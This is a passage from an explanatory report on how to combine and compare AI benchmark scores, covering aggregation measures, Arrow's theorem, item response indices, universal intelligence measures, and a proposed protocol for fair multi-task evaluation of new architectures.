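Complete and fairly obtained results can still leave readers disagreeing about which system is better. Take two agents with these human-normalised scores (0 for random play, 1 for the reference human) on the same three games:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.53 | 0.3 |
| System B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

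A has the higher mean score and B has the higher median, because A is far better than the reference human at one game but poor at the other two, while B is nearly as good as the human at all three.

The mean also depends on who the reference human was. If the reference human in Game 1 had scored four times as far above random play, both agents' scores in that game would fall by three quarters, to 1.0 and 0.225. B would then have the higher mean, 0.68 to 0.53, although neither agent had played differently. Human reference scores have changed by much more than this, as in Seaquest.

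### The interquartile mean

A single game can dominate the mean score even in a large suite. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe two agents that had normalised scores above 50 in the Atari game James Bond. The comparison covered 55 games, so James Bond alone added more than 0.9 to each agent's mean. The median, by contrast, can hide poor results, since an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without lowering it.

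"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean instead of the mean or median. To calculate it, researchers pool the scores from all runs of all games, discard the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and average the rest. With ten runs on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, that leaves 130 of 260 scores. If one game's scores are far higher than all the others, its ten scores all fall in the discarded top quarter.

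The interquartile mean doesn't work well with three games. If every run of a given game gets the same score, a third of System A's scores are 4.0, and discarding the top quarter leaves some of them in. These raise A's interquartile mean to about 0.92, just ahead of B's 0.9.

The main argument for the interquartile mean is that it needs fewer training runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, then drew small sets of runs at random to see how much the results varied. Most published results used three or five runs, and medians from so few runs were unreliable enough to put algorithms in the wrong order. For example, the algorithm OTR had a higher published median than DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better.

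A reasonably precise median took 50 to 100 runs, which few research groups can afford. When researchers artificially raised one algorithm's scores by 25%, they needed 25 runs to detect the improvement reliably using the median, and 100 runs for a 10% improvement. They needed far fewer runs using the interquartile mean.

They also recommend reporting a range instead of a single number. Their method, called a stratified bootstrap, repeatedly draws a new set of runs for each game from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score each time. The range covers the middle 95% of these scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports its Atari results this way.

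The interquartile mean can hide failures that matter when checking a generality claim. An agent that learns nothing in six of 26 games can get the same score as one that makes some progress in all of them, because those six games fall in the discarded bottom quarter. The optimality gap exposes such failures better. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually the human level of 1, with any score above the target counted as a shortfall of zero. System A's gap is 0.47 and System B's is 0.1, so B is clearly better on this measure. Agarwal and colleagues found that the order of well-known Atari agents changed with the measure, and they consider it an open question which measure is best.

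### Ranking by wins

Another approach is to count wins and ignore their size. B beats A in two of the three games, regardless of which human is the reference. Counting wins is also convenient when a suite mixes measures that have no common unit, such as accuracy and speed.

With three or more systems, however, the wins can go round in a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a real example in results on formal logic questions from the MMLU exam:

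| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of output (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, lower times and shorter outputs are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. No ranking of the three models agrees with the majority of measures on every pair. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such cycles using different sets of three measures and found them in 51 of the exam's 57 subjects.

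Averaging each system's rank across the measures avoids cycles and gives the same order as the mean win rate, a common leaderboard score. But the order of two systems can then depend on a third. On a set of history questions, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 ranked fifth. The researchers then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude dropped a place on speed, while GPT-3.5, which was faster than both, kept its place. As a result, Claude fell to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5. Adding a model caused such a reversal in 44 of the 57 subjects. A developer that reports a mean win rate can therefore affect its system's position by choosing which other systems to include.

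The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings avoids all such problems. His theorem applies when there are at least three systems and at least two measures or tasks, each of which ranks the systems. Suppose a method must produce a complete and consistent overall ranking from every possible combination of individual rankings. It can't then satisfy all three of these conditions:

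- If every task ranks one system above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two systems depends only on how each task orders those two.
- No single task always decides the overall ranking.

Majority voting fails to give a consistent ranking when there is a cycle, and the average rank breaks the second condition.

The theorem covers only methods that use nothing but the order of the systems on each task, so it does not show that every combined ranking is useless. Averaging the scores also uses the size of each gap, so adding a third system does not change the order of the first two if the scoring scale stays fixed. However, someone has to decide how large a gap in one game equals a given gap in another, and the change of reference human in Game 1 shows how much that decision matters.

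Gordienko and colleagues also point out that some combinations of results don't occur in practice. Cycles can't occur if the models can be arranged along a line so that, on each measure, one model does best and the others do worse the further they are from it in either direction. A line from small to large models might work, with the fastest models at one end and the most accurate at the other. Such a line existed for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined. A new architecture that is strong where existing models are weak may not fit on the line, so this solution is probably least reliable for the systems discussed here.

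*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) proposes another option, a partial order, which leaves some pairs of systems unranked. This is less convenient for a leaderboard than a full ranking, but it describes the three models in the table more accurately.

### Placing systems through the tests they share

All of these methods are simplest when every system has been tested on every benchmark, which rarely happens. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Averaging only the available scores would favor models tested only on easy benchmarks, and counting missing scores as zero would penalize models for tests that nobody ran on them.

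Educational testers solved a similar problem with item response theory, which allows them to compare students who took different exams. Ho and colleagues adapted it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general capability scale run by the research group Epoch AI. If *C* is a system's capability, *D* a benchmark's difficulty and *α* the benchmark's slope, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

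A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates systems near that difficulty more sharply.

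A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing values that fit the known scores. In a small invented example, suppose that all slopes are 1 and the results are as follows:

| | Easy test | Hard test | Timetabling puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 50% | 12% | – |
| System Q | – | 50% | – |
| Tern | – | – | 81% |

Only the differences between capabilities and difficulties matter, so P's capability can be set to 0. The easy test then has difficulty 0, because P scored 50% on it. P's 12% on the hard test implies a difficulty of about 2, and Q's 50% on that test gives Q a capability of 2. The model predicts that Q would score about 88% on the easy test, which it has never taken. This comparison is possible because P took both tests.

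Tern, the hypothetical timetable solver, has no such connection. Its 81% score shows only that its capability is about 1.45 above the difficulty of its own puzzles. Its capability could be 0 and the puzzles' difficulty −1.45, or its capability could be 10 and their difficulty 8.55. Both fit the score equally well, and running the same puzzles more times would not show which is right.

Testing a known system on Tern's puzzles provides a connection, but one connection is not enough if the puzzles' slope is also unknown. The transformer's 64% and Tern's 81% give two equations for three unknowns, which are Tern's capability and the puzzles' difficulty and slope. The developer needs to test at least two known systems of clearly different ability on the puzzles, or run Tern on established tests. A statistical model can assume a typical slope instead, but Tern's position would then depend largely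 on that assumption.

The real cases have the same problem. AXIOM's developers tested it on their own suite, Gameworld 10k, on which no language model in this report has been tested. BBF and DreamerV3 have been tested on both Gameworld and Atari, but their Gameworld scores were almost identical, so they give little idea of how much ability a point on Gameworld represents. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has been tested on the ARC tests, but the Epoch Capabilities Index includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90% after rescaling.

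### Scores that are missing by choice

Whether missing results do any harm depends on why they are missing. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes results missing completely at random, for instance because a connection timed out, from results missing because of what they would have been. One of its simulations deletes all the wrong answers to some questions. A developer that publishes only its good results produces a similar pattern.

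An item response model corrects for choosing easy tests by giving less credit for high scores on them, but it doesn't correct for choosing tests on which a system does unusually well for its general ability. Suppose a model takes eight benchmarks, all with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, and scores 70, 66, 64, 60, 40, 36, 34 and 30%. The average is 50%, so its estimated capability is 145. If the developer publishes only the best four scores, which is enough to meet the index's minimum, the average is 65% and the estimate rises to about 151.

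Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. To reduce this bias, it runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. This works for well-known language models, but a small developer's unusual system is unlikely to attract that much outside testing, so the bias is probably worst for such systems.

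Even with complete data, the index assumes that one number can describe a system's abilities. Ho and colleagues recognise that this is false but find that it works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation. The exceptions followed a pattern, with several Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, and some Gemini models doing the reverse.

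The order of the models also seems fairly robust. *Messier* (2026) fits a simpler statistical model, in which all slopes are equal, to a different collection of results. Its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. But this evidence covers only models that developers already test on similar benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, and many new architectures start out as specialised models.

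### Why no weighting is neutral

Every overall score gives some weight to each task, even if nobody chose the weights. In the three-game example, A has the higher weighted mean whenever Game 1 counts for more than about 16% of the total. Equal weights give Game 1 33%, so A comes out ahead.

With equal weights, the combined score also depends on how the suite's makers divide up the tasks. If they split one benchmark into two similar halves, it counts twice. Ho and colleagues say their method has this flaw too, because it uses whole-benchmark scores instead of answers to individual questions. The 2025 Atari paper avoids a similar problem by averaging the variants of each game first, so a game with many variants counts no more than a game with one.

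An item response model weights benchmarks statistically, giving the most influence to those that separate existing systems most consistently. This is sensible for ranking those systems. But if a benchmark tests an ability unrelated to those the other benchmarks test, the model treats its scores as noise and gives them less weight. A new architecture that excelled at that ability would gain little in the combined score.

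A score that gave equal weight to every possible task could not rank algorithms, because of the no free lunch theorems. In the version for learning from examples, an algorithm sees some inputs with their correct labels and must predict the labels of new inputs. If every possible labelling is equally likely, all algorithms have the same average accuracy on the new inputs.

A case with three new inputs and two possible labels, yes and no, shows how the proof works. There are eight possible labellings. Whatever an algorithm predicts, one labelling agrees with it on all three inputs, three agree on two, three agree on one, and one agrees on none. The average is 1.5 correct out of three, the same as guessing. Seeing the training examples doesn't help, because all eight labellings remain equally likely afterwards.

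That assumption is the weak point in applying the theorem to real systems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that, under the uniform assumption, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure, whereas nearly all possible data has none. At most one in 512 binary strings of a given length has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string. A suite that weighted all possible tasks equally would therefore consist almost entirely of noise.

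So the theorem allows one architecture to be better than another in practice, but only relative to some view of which tasks are likely or important.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to find a weighting that did not depend on human interests. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If *π* is the agent and *μ* an environment, its intelligence is

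Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and that gives a total reward of at most 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much.

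Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is preferable. An agent that follows this principle should do well on average under these weights. The measure also penalises narrow systems. The chess computer Deep Blue would get a high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue could do nothing in the other environments. A very basic program that records which actions have brought rewards would score higher.

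Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore develops a version that researchers can run on real agents. The weights also fall very quickly as *K* increases. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the others.

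A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language. Legg and Hutter measure it on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine, which sets the weight of each environment, can decide which agents score well. In one of their constructions, an agent's first action earns it either the maximum reward forever or nothing. They choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short description that it gets 99.9% of the weight. Any agent that makes the right first move then scores above 0.999, and any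 agent that makes the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

Any strategy that a computer can carry out, even always doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as desired with a suitable choice of reference machine. The theoretical agent AIXI, which gets the highest possible score on the machine used to define it, scores close to the minimum on some others.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. An ordinary programming language would probably give more sensible rankings. But there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. One idea is to allow only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard.

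Real suites are much smaller, but their makers also have to decide how much each task matters, even when they have no system of their own to promote. The Atari suite gives weight to quick reactions and recognising things on a screen, and VERSES's suite to objects that collide in simple ways. ARC-AGI-3 rewards working out unfamiliar rules in few moves, while Epoch's index favours abilities that developers of language models already measure.

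### Chollet's alternative: how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, the designer of the ARC tests, accepts that there is no neutral set of tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and argues that measuring intelligence makes sense only for a stated range of tasks, which he calls a scope. He considers the value of one scope relative to another entirely subjective, and recommends using tasks that matter to people.

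Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to do well at other sports, so it is reasonable to speak of general fitness. But even a very fit person can't survive on Venus, and human thinking is similarly specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest route.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills within a given scope of tasks. Skill alone shows little about intelligence, because developers can get a high score on any known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. His measure therefore accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how different the test was from that experience. If two equally prepared agents reach the same score in a new game, but one needs ten hours of practice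 and the other needs one, the second is more intelligent by this definition.

This suits many claims about new architectures, since VERSES and Sapient Intelligence both emphasise learning from little data. It would also change how people assess AXIOM's built-in assumptions about objects. Chollet would allow some of these, because he thinks a fair test should assume the knowledge people seem to be born with, including that objects persist and affect each other by contact. AXIOM's assumption that every object has a single colour goes beyond this knowledge, so a fair comparison would have to count it as an advantage.

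The definition is hard to apply to large language models. A tester would have to know what was in the training data and how closely it resembled the test, and most developers do not publish this. Chollet advises against using such a test on systems with more knowledge than the test assumes, which would rule out most of the models people want to compare.

People also disagree about whether efficiency is the right thing to measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Many buyers don't need to settle this, because a system that needed a million examples to learn their task is as useful to them as one that needed a hundred.

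### A single score or a profile

Developers can also publish a profile, which gives the result on each task separately. *AI Cartography* (2026) includes a proof that two systems can have the same total score but different abilities whenever a benchmark measures more than one ability. For example, a system that scores 90% on coding and 50% on images has the same average as one that scores 50% on coding and 90% on images.

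A long table is difficult to read, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend a graph that shows the share of runs above each possible score. For the three-game example, some points on the two curves would be:

| Share of runs above | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| System B | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The mean and the median disagree because the curves cross. If one system's curve were at least as high as the other's everywhere, that system would do at least as well on the mean, the median and the interquartile mean. Agarwal and colleagues say that one curve is rarely at least as high everywhere in suites with many tasks.

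A single score is still better than individual benchmarks for following progress over several years, because each benchmark quickly becomes too easy and an index can connect old and new ones. It may also predict other abilities better. Ho and colleagues compared their index with the length of software tasks that models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The index explained 85% of the variation in task length, while the median for individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The models were mostly large language models with similar strengths, so the result may not hold for a system with a very different design.

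Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity are a compromise between a single overall score and separate results for every task. A model might score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall, and a buyer learns more from both scores than from the 155 alone.

For a new architecture, a profile of separate results is usually more informative than an average, because the architecture is likely to do well on some tasks and poorly on others. An average would have hidden Mamba-2's weakness at copying from its input, for example. Readers can also weight the results in a profile themselves, but they can't recover those results from an average. However, a profile gives a developer more results to choose from for a press release than a single score whose formula it published before the tests.

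## What a fair multi-task evaluation requires

Developers who announce their tasks, comparisons and scoring formula before the first run give up most of their freedom to pick a flattering result afterwards. A full protocol for testing a new architecture on many tasks has ten steps:

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the result that would refute it | changing the claim to fit the results |
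| 2. Define the population of tasks | applying the results to tasks of a different kind |
| 3. Draw the test tasks at random and hide them until the developers submit their final code | picking favourable tasks, or tuning a system to them |
| 4. Provide an adapter for each kind of input and output | mistaking a faulty connection for a weak system |
| 5. Separate pretrained systems from those that start from nothing | crediting the architecture with earlier learning |
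| 6. Fix the data, computation and tuning budgets | crediting the architecture with extra resources |
| 7. Include a strong conventional baseline, and the new system with its new component replaced | beating a weak rival, or crediting the wrong component |
| 8. Run each system several times | reporting a lucky run |
| 9. Publish every result, including failures and exclusions | selective demonstration |
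| 10. Have an outsider run the test | mistakes and bias that developers miss in their own work |

### Before the first run

The start-up behind Tern, the hypothetical timetable solver, said its architecture reasons better than transformers. No result could refute this, because the company did not say which tasks count as reasoning. It could instead claim that, on most kinds of grid-based planning puzzle, Tern's architecture solves more new examples than a transformer of the same size when both are trained on 1,000 examples of that puzzle. This claim would be false if the transformer solved more on most kinds.

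Researchers in medicine and psychology often preregister their studies, which means publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they start. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argued in *Preregistering NLP Research* that language-processing researchers should do the same. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that the plan can specify the tuning method instead of fixing every setting, and that researchers can run preliminary experiments if they keep them separate from the final test.

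Next, the organisers decide which tasks the claim covers. For Tern, the rule might be that a puzzle fits on a grid, has an answer that a program can check, and takes a person no more than five minutes to learn. The organisers collect 200 kinds of puzzle that meet the rule and keep them private, but publish a dozen others for practice. After the start-up submits its final code, the organisers draw 40 of the 200, perhaps using public lottery numbers so that nobody can influence the draw.

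Closely related tasks give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If 30 of the 200 puzzles are variants of Sudoku, the organisers should treat them as one family. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the standard error was three times as large when the calculation accounted for this grouping.

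An adapter turns each puzzle into a form the system accepts, and the system's output into an answer the harness can mark. A small fault here can ruin a score, as work on the robotics harness vla-eval showed. The organisers can catch many faults by sending known correct answers through the adapter and checking that they get full marks. The adapter also shouldn't do any of the solving. If it lists the legal moves for one system, the others need the same list.

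Pretrained systems have such a large head start that they need a separate track. The BabyLM Challenge is a contest for language models trained from scratch. Its standard tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words of training text and ten passes over it, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). Left-to-right, gap-filling and diffusion-style models have all competed under these limits.

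BabyLM limits the amount of training text but not computation. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first edition, objects that training for hundreds of passes over the text makes it harder to take part on a university budget, and suggests rewarding efficient use of computation in future. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that fixing the amount of text still leaves the architecture, vocabulary, training objective and many other choices open. A BabyLM win is therefore good evidence for a whole training recipe but weak evidence for any single part of it.

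As with the looped model, the choice of budget can change which method wins. In *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026), the ranking of training methods depends on whether the budget counts parameter updates, evaluations of candidate solutions, or elapsed time. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) compares a new training method with the standard one in two ways. The new method was more accurate when each method trained until it stopped improving, a comparison that shows the resources each needs to reach its best result. When both made the same number of passes over the data, the new method's accuracy fell on one set of images. Organisers should name the main budget in advance and also report the other resources.

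### How many tasks are enough

Tern's test needs three systems: Tern, a well-tuned transformer of the same size, and a version of Tern with a standard layer in place of its new memory module. The organisers train each system from scratch five times on each of the 40 puzzles, which takes 40 × 3 × 5 = 600 runs. They then average each system's five scores on each puzzle, and the system with the higher average wins that puzzle. A tie counts as half a win.

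If *w* is the share of *n* tasks that Tern wins against one rival, the usual normal approximation gives a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*)

When *w* is close to one half, this is about 0.98/√*n*:

| Number of tasks | Margin on either side of the win rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 57 points |
| 26 | 19 points |
| 40 | 15 points |
| 96 | 10 points |
| 384 | 5 points |

With three tasks, the margin of error around a 50% win rate is more than 50 points in either direction, so it covers every possible result. This approximation is poor for so few tasks, but an exact calculation also shows how easily chance could produce a clean sweep. If two systems are equally good, each has a one in eight chance of beating the other on all three tasks. Even the 26 games of Atari 100k leave a margin of 19 points.

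Suppose Tern beats the transformer on 28 of the 40 puzzles, or 70%. The range is then about 56% to 84%, which supports the claim that Tern's architecture is better on most grid puzzles of this kind. If Tern beats the version without its memory module on 22 puzzles, or 55%, the range is about 40% to 70%. The organisers then can't tell whether the module helps, so the start-up shouldn't credit the module with Tern's win over the transformer. If the claim covered only the 200 puzzles in the collection, the margins would be about a tenth smaller, because the 40 tested are a fifth of them.

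More runs per puzzle can't make up for having few puzzles. The draw may include an unusual number of puzzles that suit Tern, and running the same ones again does nothing about that. Miller's formula for average scores separates the two sources of error. If *V*ₜ is the variance between tasks, *V*ᵣ the variance between runs of the same task, and *K* the number of runs per task, then

standard error = √((*V*ₜ + *V*ᵣ/*K*)/*n*)

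More runs per puzzle reduce only the error from run-to-run variation. If Tern's lead over the transformer has a standard deviation of 20 points from puzzle to puzzle and another 20 from run to run, then testing 40 puzzles with five runs each gives a 95% margin of error of 6.8 points on the average lead. Fifty runs each would take ten times the computation and reduce the margin only to 6.3 points. Using the same 200 runs per system on 200 puzzles, one run each, would reduce it to 3.9 points.

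*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed 83 every time and solved 10 every time, so repeating the test gave new information about only the other 35.

A few repeat runs are still worthwhile, because they show whether a system is erratic and because building an adapter for a new puzzle may take more work than running an old one again. The organisers should fix the number of runs in advance, since random variation pulls the win rate towards 50% when there are few runs.

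The calculation also assumes that each system trains separately on each puzzle. A developer normally trains a language model once and tests it on everything, so one lucky training run can raise all 40 scores. Asking each question five times doesn't reveal this. The developer would have to train the model again, and few developers can afford to retrain a large model.

### AlgoPerf

The AlgoPerf benchmark follows many of these steps, although it compares training algorithms (optimisers) rather than architectures. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced it with a joint score across tasks, to reward algorithms that are useful in general.

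Each task, or workload, has a fixed dataset, model, target score and time limit. The workloads include translation, speech recognition, medical scans and the properties of molecules. Entrants supply only a few functions, such as the rule for updating the parameters. The organisers measure how long each entry takes to reach the target on identical machines.

The first competition had two sets of tuning rules. For external tuning, entrants specified a range of settings, and the organisers tried five combinations on each workload and kept the fastest. They repeated this five times and used the median. For self-tuning, the algorithm had to run without outside tuning, and any time it spent trying settings counted toward its total time.

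*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 18 entries. The external-tuning winner, Distributed Shampoo, trained models about 28% faster than the baseline on average. The self-tuning winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, was about 8% faster than its own baseline. No entry reached the target on all eight main workloads. When the researchers left out one workload at a time, the winners stayed the same in all but one case, so the result depended little on any single workload.

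The organisers also made six modified workloads after entrants had submitted their code. Leaving these out changed the order of only two entries. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended dropping them because of the work involved, but acknowledged that they may have discouraged entrants from tuning their algorithms to the known workloads. This result is weak evidence against using hidden tasks to test new architectures, because the modified workloads were fairly similar to the originals, while claims about architectures often extend to quite different tasks.

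*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports self-tuning results for 13 entries on an updated set of nine workloads. Each entry had to use the same settings for all nine. A new version of Schedule-Free AdamW came first, reaching the target on six.

The second-place entry shows why a test should include a version without the new component. It used AdEMAMix, which is the popular algorithm AdamW plus a slow-moving average of past corrections. The entrants had set this average to take effect gradually over 500,000 steps, but the workloads lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000, so the new component did almost nothing and the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Another entry that did use the slow average came 12th. Someone who saw only the ranking could easily have credited the new component with second place.

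The same study shows how much the tuning rules matter. The researchers tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four algorithms and scored them by speed. When they chose the best settings for each workload separately, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. With one combination for all nine workloads, NAdamW led 0.99 to 0.93. Both rules are reasonable, since some users can tune for every task and others can't, but an organiser who picked the rule after seeing the scores could decide which algorithm won.

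To test architectures, AlgoPerf's organisers would have to reverse its main rule, which prevents entrants from changing the model. Entrants would supply the model, and the organisers would fix the data and the amount of tuning. The organisers couldn't give everyone the same training algorithm, because one that suits transformers may not suit a new design, and VERSES's agent AXIOM has no neural network for such an algorithm to train.

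Entries would need adapters for images, sound, text and graphs. The organisers should report accuracy at a fixed number of operations as well as the time taken. With nine workloads, a win rate has a margin of error of about 33 percentage points, which is too wide to support a claim about tasks in general.

### ArchSpace

In November, *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a public platform of the same name for comparing language model architectures. Contributors first post a proposal that describes the change, the reasons for it, the baseline and the test plan. They then submit their code, trained models, logs and failed trials for public review. The new model and the baseline use the same training text and tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens.

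The comparison has two phases. In the first, contributors train models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and fit a curve to predict the error at larger budgets. For the platform's two baselines, such predictions were within 0.5% of the measured error for training runs up to about ten times larger. In the second phase, contributors train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 160 billion tokens and test its knowledge, mathematical ability and use of long texts.

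Contributors can choose how much tuning to do in the first phase. The lowest level reuses the baseline's settings, the next tries several model sizes, and the highest also tunes the learning rate (the size of each correction) and the batch size. Reusing the baseline's settings puts an unusual design at a disadvantage, so a poor result at that level is weak evidence against the design. Even for one of the baselines, the learning rate the researchers selected in the second phase was 3.6 times the predicted one.

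ArchSpace comes close to the full protocol for ordinary language models, but it is much less suitable for other systems. Tern reads grids, and an active inference agent needs an environment to act in. A diffusion language model could train on the same text, but ArchSpace's first phase compares models by how well they predict text, and a diffusion model usually gives only a lower bound on the text's probability. Contributors also run their own experiments. Reviewers can check the records, but that is not an independent test.

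### Every Eval Ever

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the ninth step, publishing the results. It describes a shared format and public database for results from any source, and reports that by May the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results gathered from 31 formats.

Each record lists the model, the settings, the score and who ran the test, and can include the answers to individual questions. It distinguishes tests by the developer from tests by an independent party, which is a first step toward recording the degrees of independence discussed for SubQ. If a source doesn't give a setting, the record marks it as missing instead of assuming a default. Contributors can't overwrite accepted records, so when two results conflict, both stay in the database and anyone can look for the cause.

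Differences in how a test is run or scored can change results substantially. The language model LLaMA 65B has two published scores on the MMLU exam, 63.7 and 48.8, because two evaluation harnesses ran the exam differently. Perplexity, another common measure, depends on whether the calculation averages over tokens or words. For Llama-2-7B, the same predictions give 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A new architecture that divides text differently could look much better or worse for this reason alone.

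So far, most records are incomplete. Averaged over the 31 formats, only 23% of records include the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and only 3% include the number of parameters. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* expresses hope that reporting habits will change once there is a standard. One of the project's leaders says fuller records could especially help small developers.

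To help compare architectures, the format would need standard fields for the type of design, the training data and computation, any pretraining, the number of tuning trials, and the adapter. It should also link each system to the version with the new component replaced. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the format works best for text models and only partly supports tests with several agents.

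The Every Eval Ever database can't reveal a test that nobody submitted. If it linked each set of results to a plan written before testing, readers could see, for example, that a developer had promised 40 results and published 31. Every Eval Ever doesn't run evaluations, so someone else would still have to check that the results are right.

### Objections to a standard protocol

Cost is probably the most serious problem. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of The Well, a suite of 16 scientific datasets. To test one new architecture, evaluators train it for 12 hours on each dataset at each of five learning rates, which takes 960 hours on an H100 chip and costs about $2,400. Testing three systems with five runs each would cost about $36,000. Evaluators can shorten a question-and-answer benchmark by keeping only its most informative questions, and one group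 cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. No general shortcut like this exists for tests that train a model on each task.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that rigorous benchmarking is feasible for most reinforcement learning researchers. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple environments, then checked how reliable smaller samples would have been. When all environments counted equally, the calculated ranges could be trusted only after about 100 runs per environment, while well-known papers often use between one and five.

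The requirement is less strict for a win rate over many randomly drawn tasks, because each task counts as one observation and the organisers don't need a precise average for any of them. But they then can't say with confidence which tasks a system is better at. Jordan and colleagues also found that adding environments reduced the uncertainty, which is another reason to use a limited budget for more tasks.

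Sharing results would lower the cost further. In Tern's test, the transformer accounts for 200 of the 600 runs, and the organisers could do those runs once and reuse the scores for every later entrant. IBM Research puts the cost of reproducing the results in Every Eval Ever at up to $370,000, so the potential savings are large. But a new architecture has no existing results to reuse, so someone still has to pay for its runs. A group that can't afford them can still publish a narrower claim.

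People also worry that a standard will arrive too early and favour the systems that exist at the time. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, explains in Tech Brew's *Some researchers are rethinking how to measure AI intelligence* that teams often keep an old benchmark because getting a new one to work can take months and a lot of computation. It therefore makes sense to standardise the procedure and let the tasks change. Developers of an unusual system and their rivals could both propose new kinds of task before a draw.

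AlgoPerf has added a workload and replaced its machines, and Every Eval Ever can add fields without altering old records. Such changes make results from different versions harder to compare.

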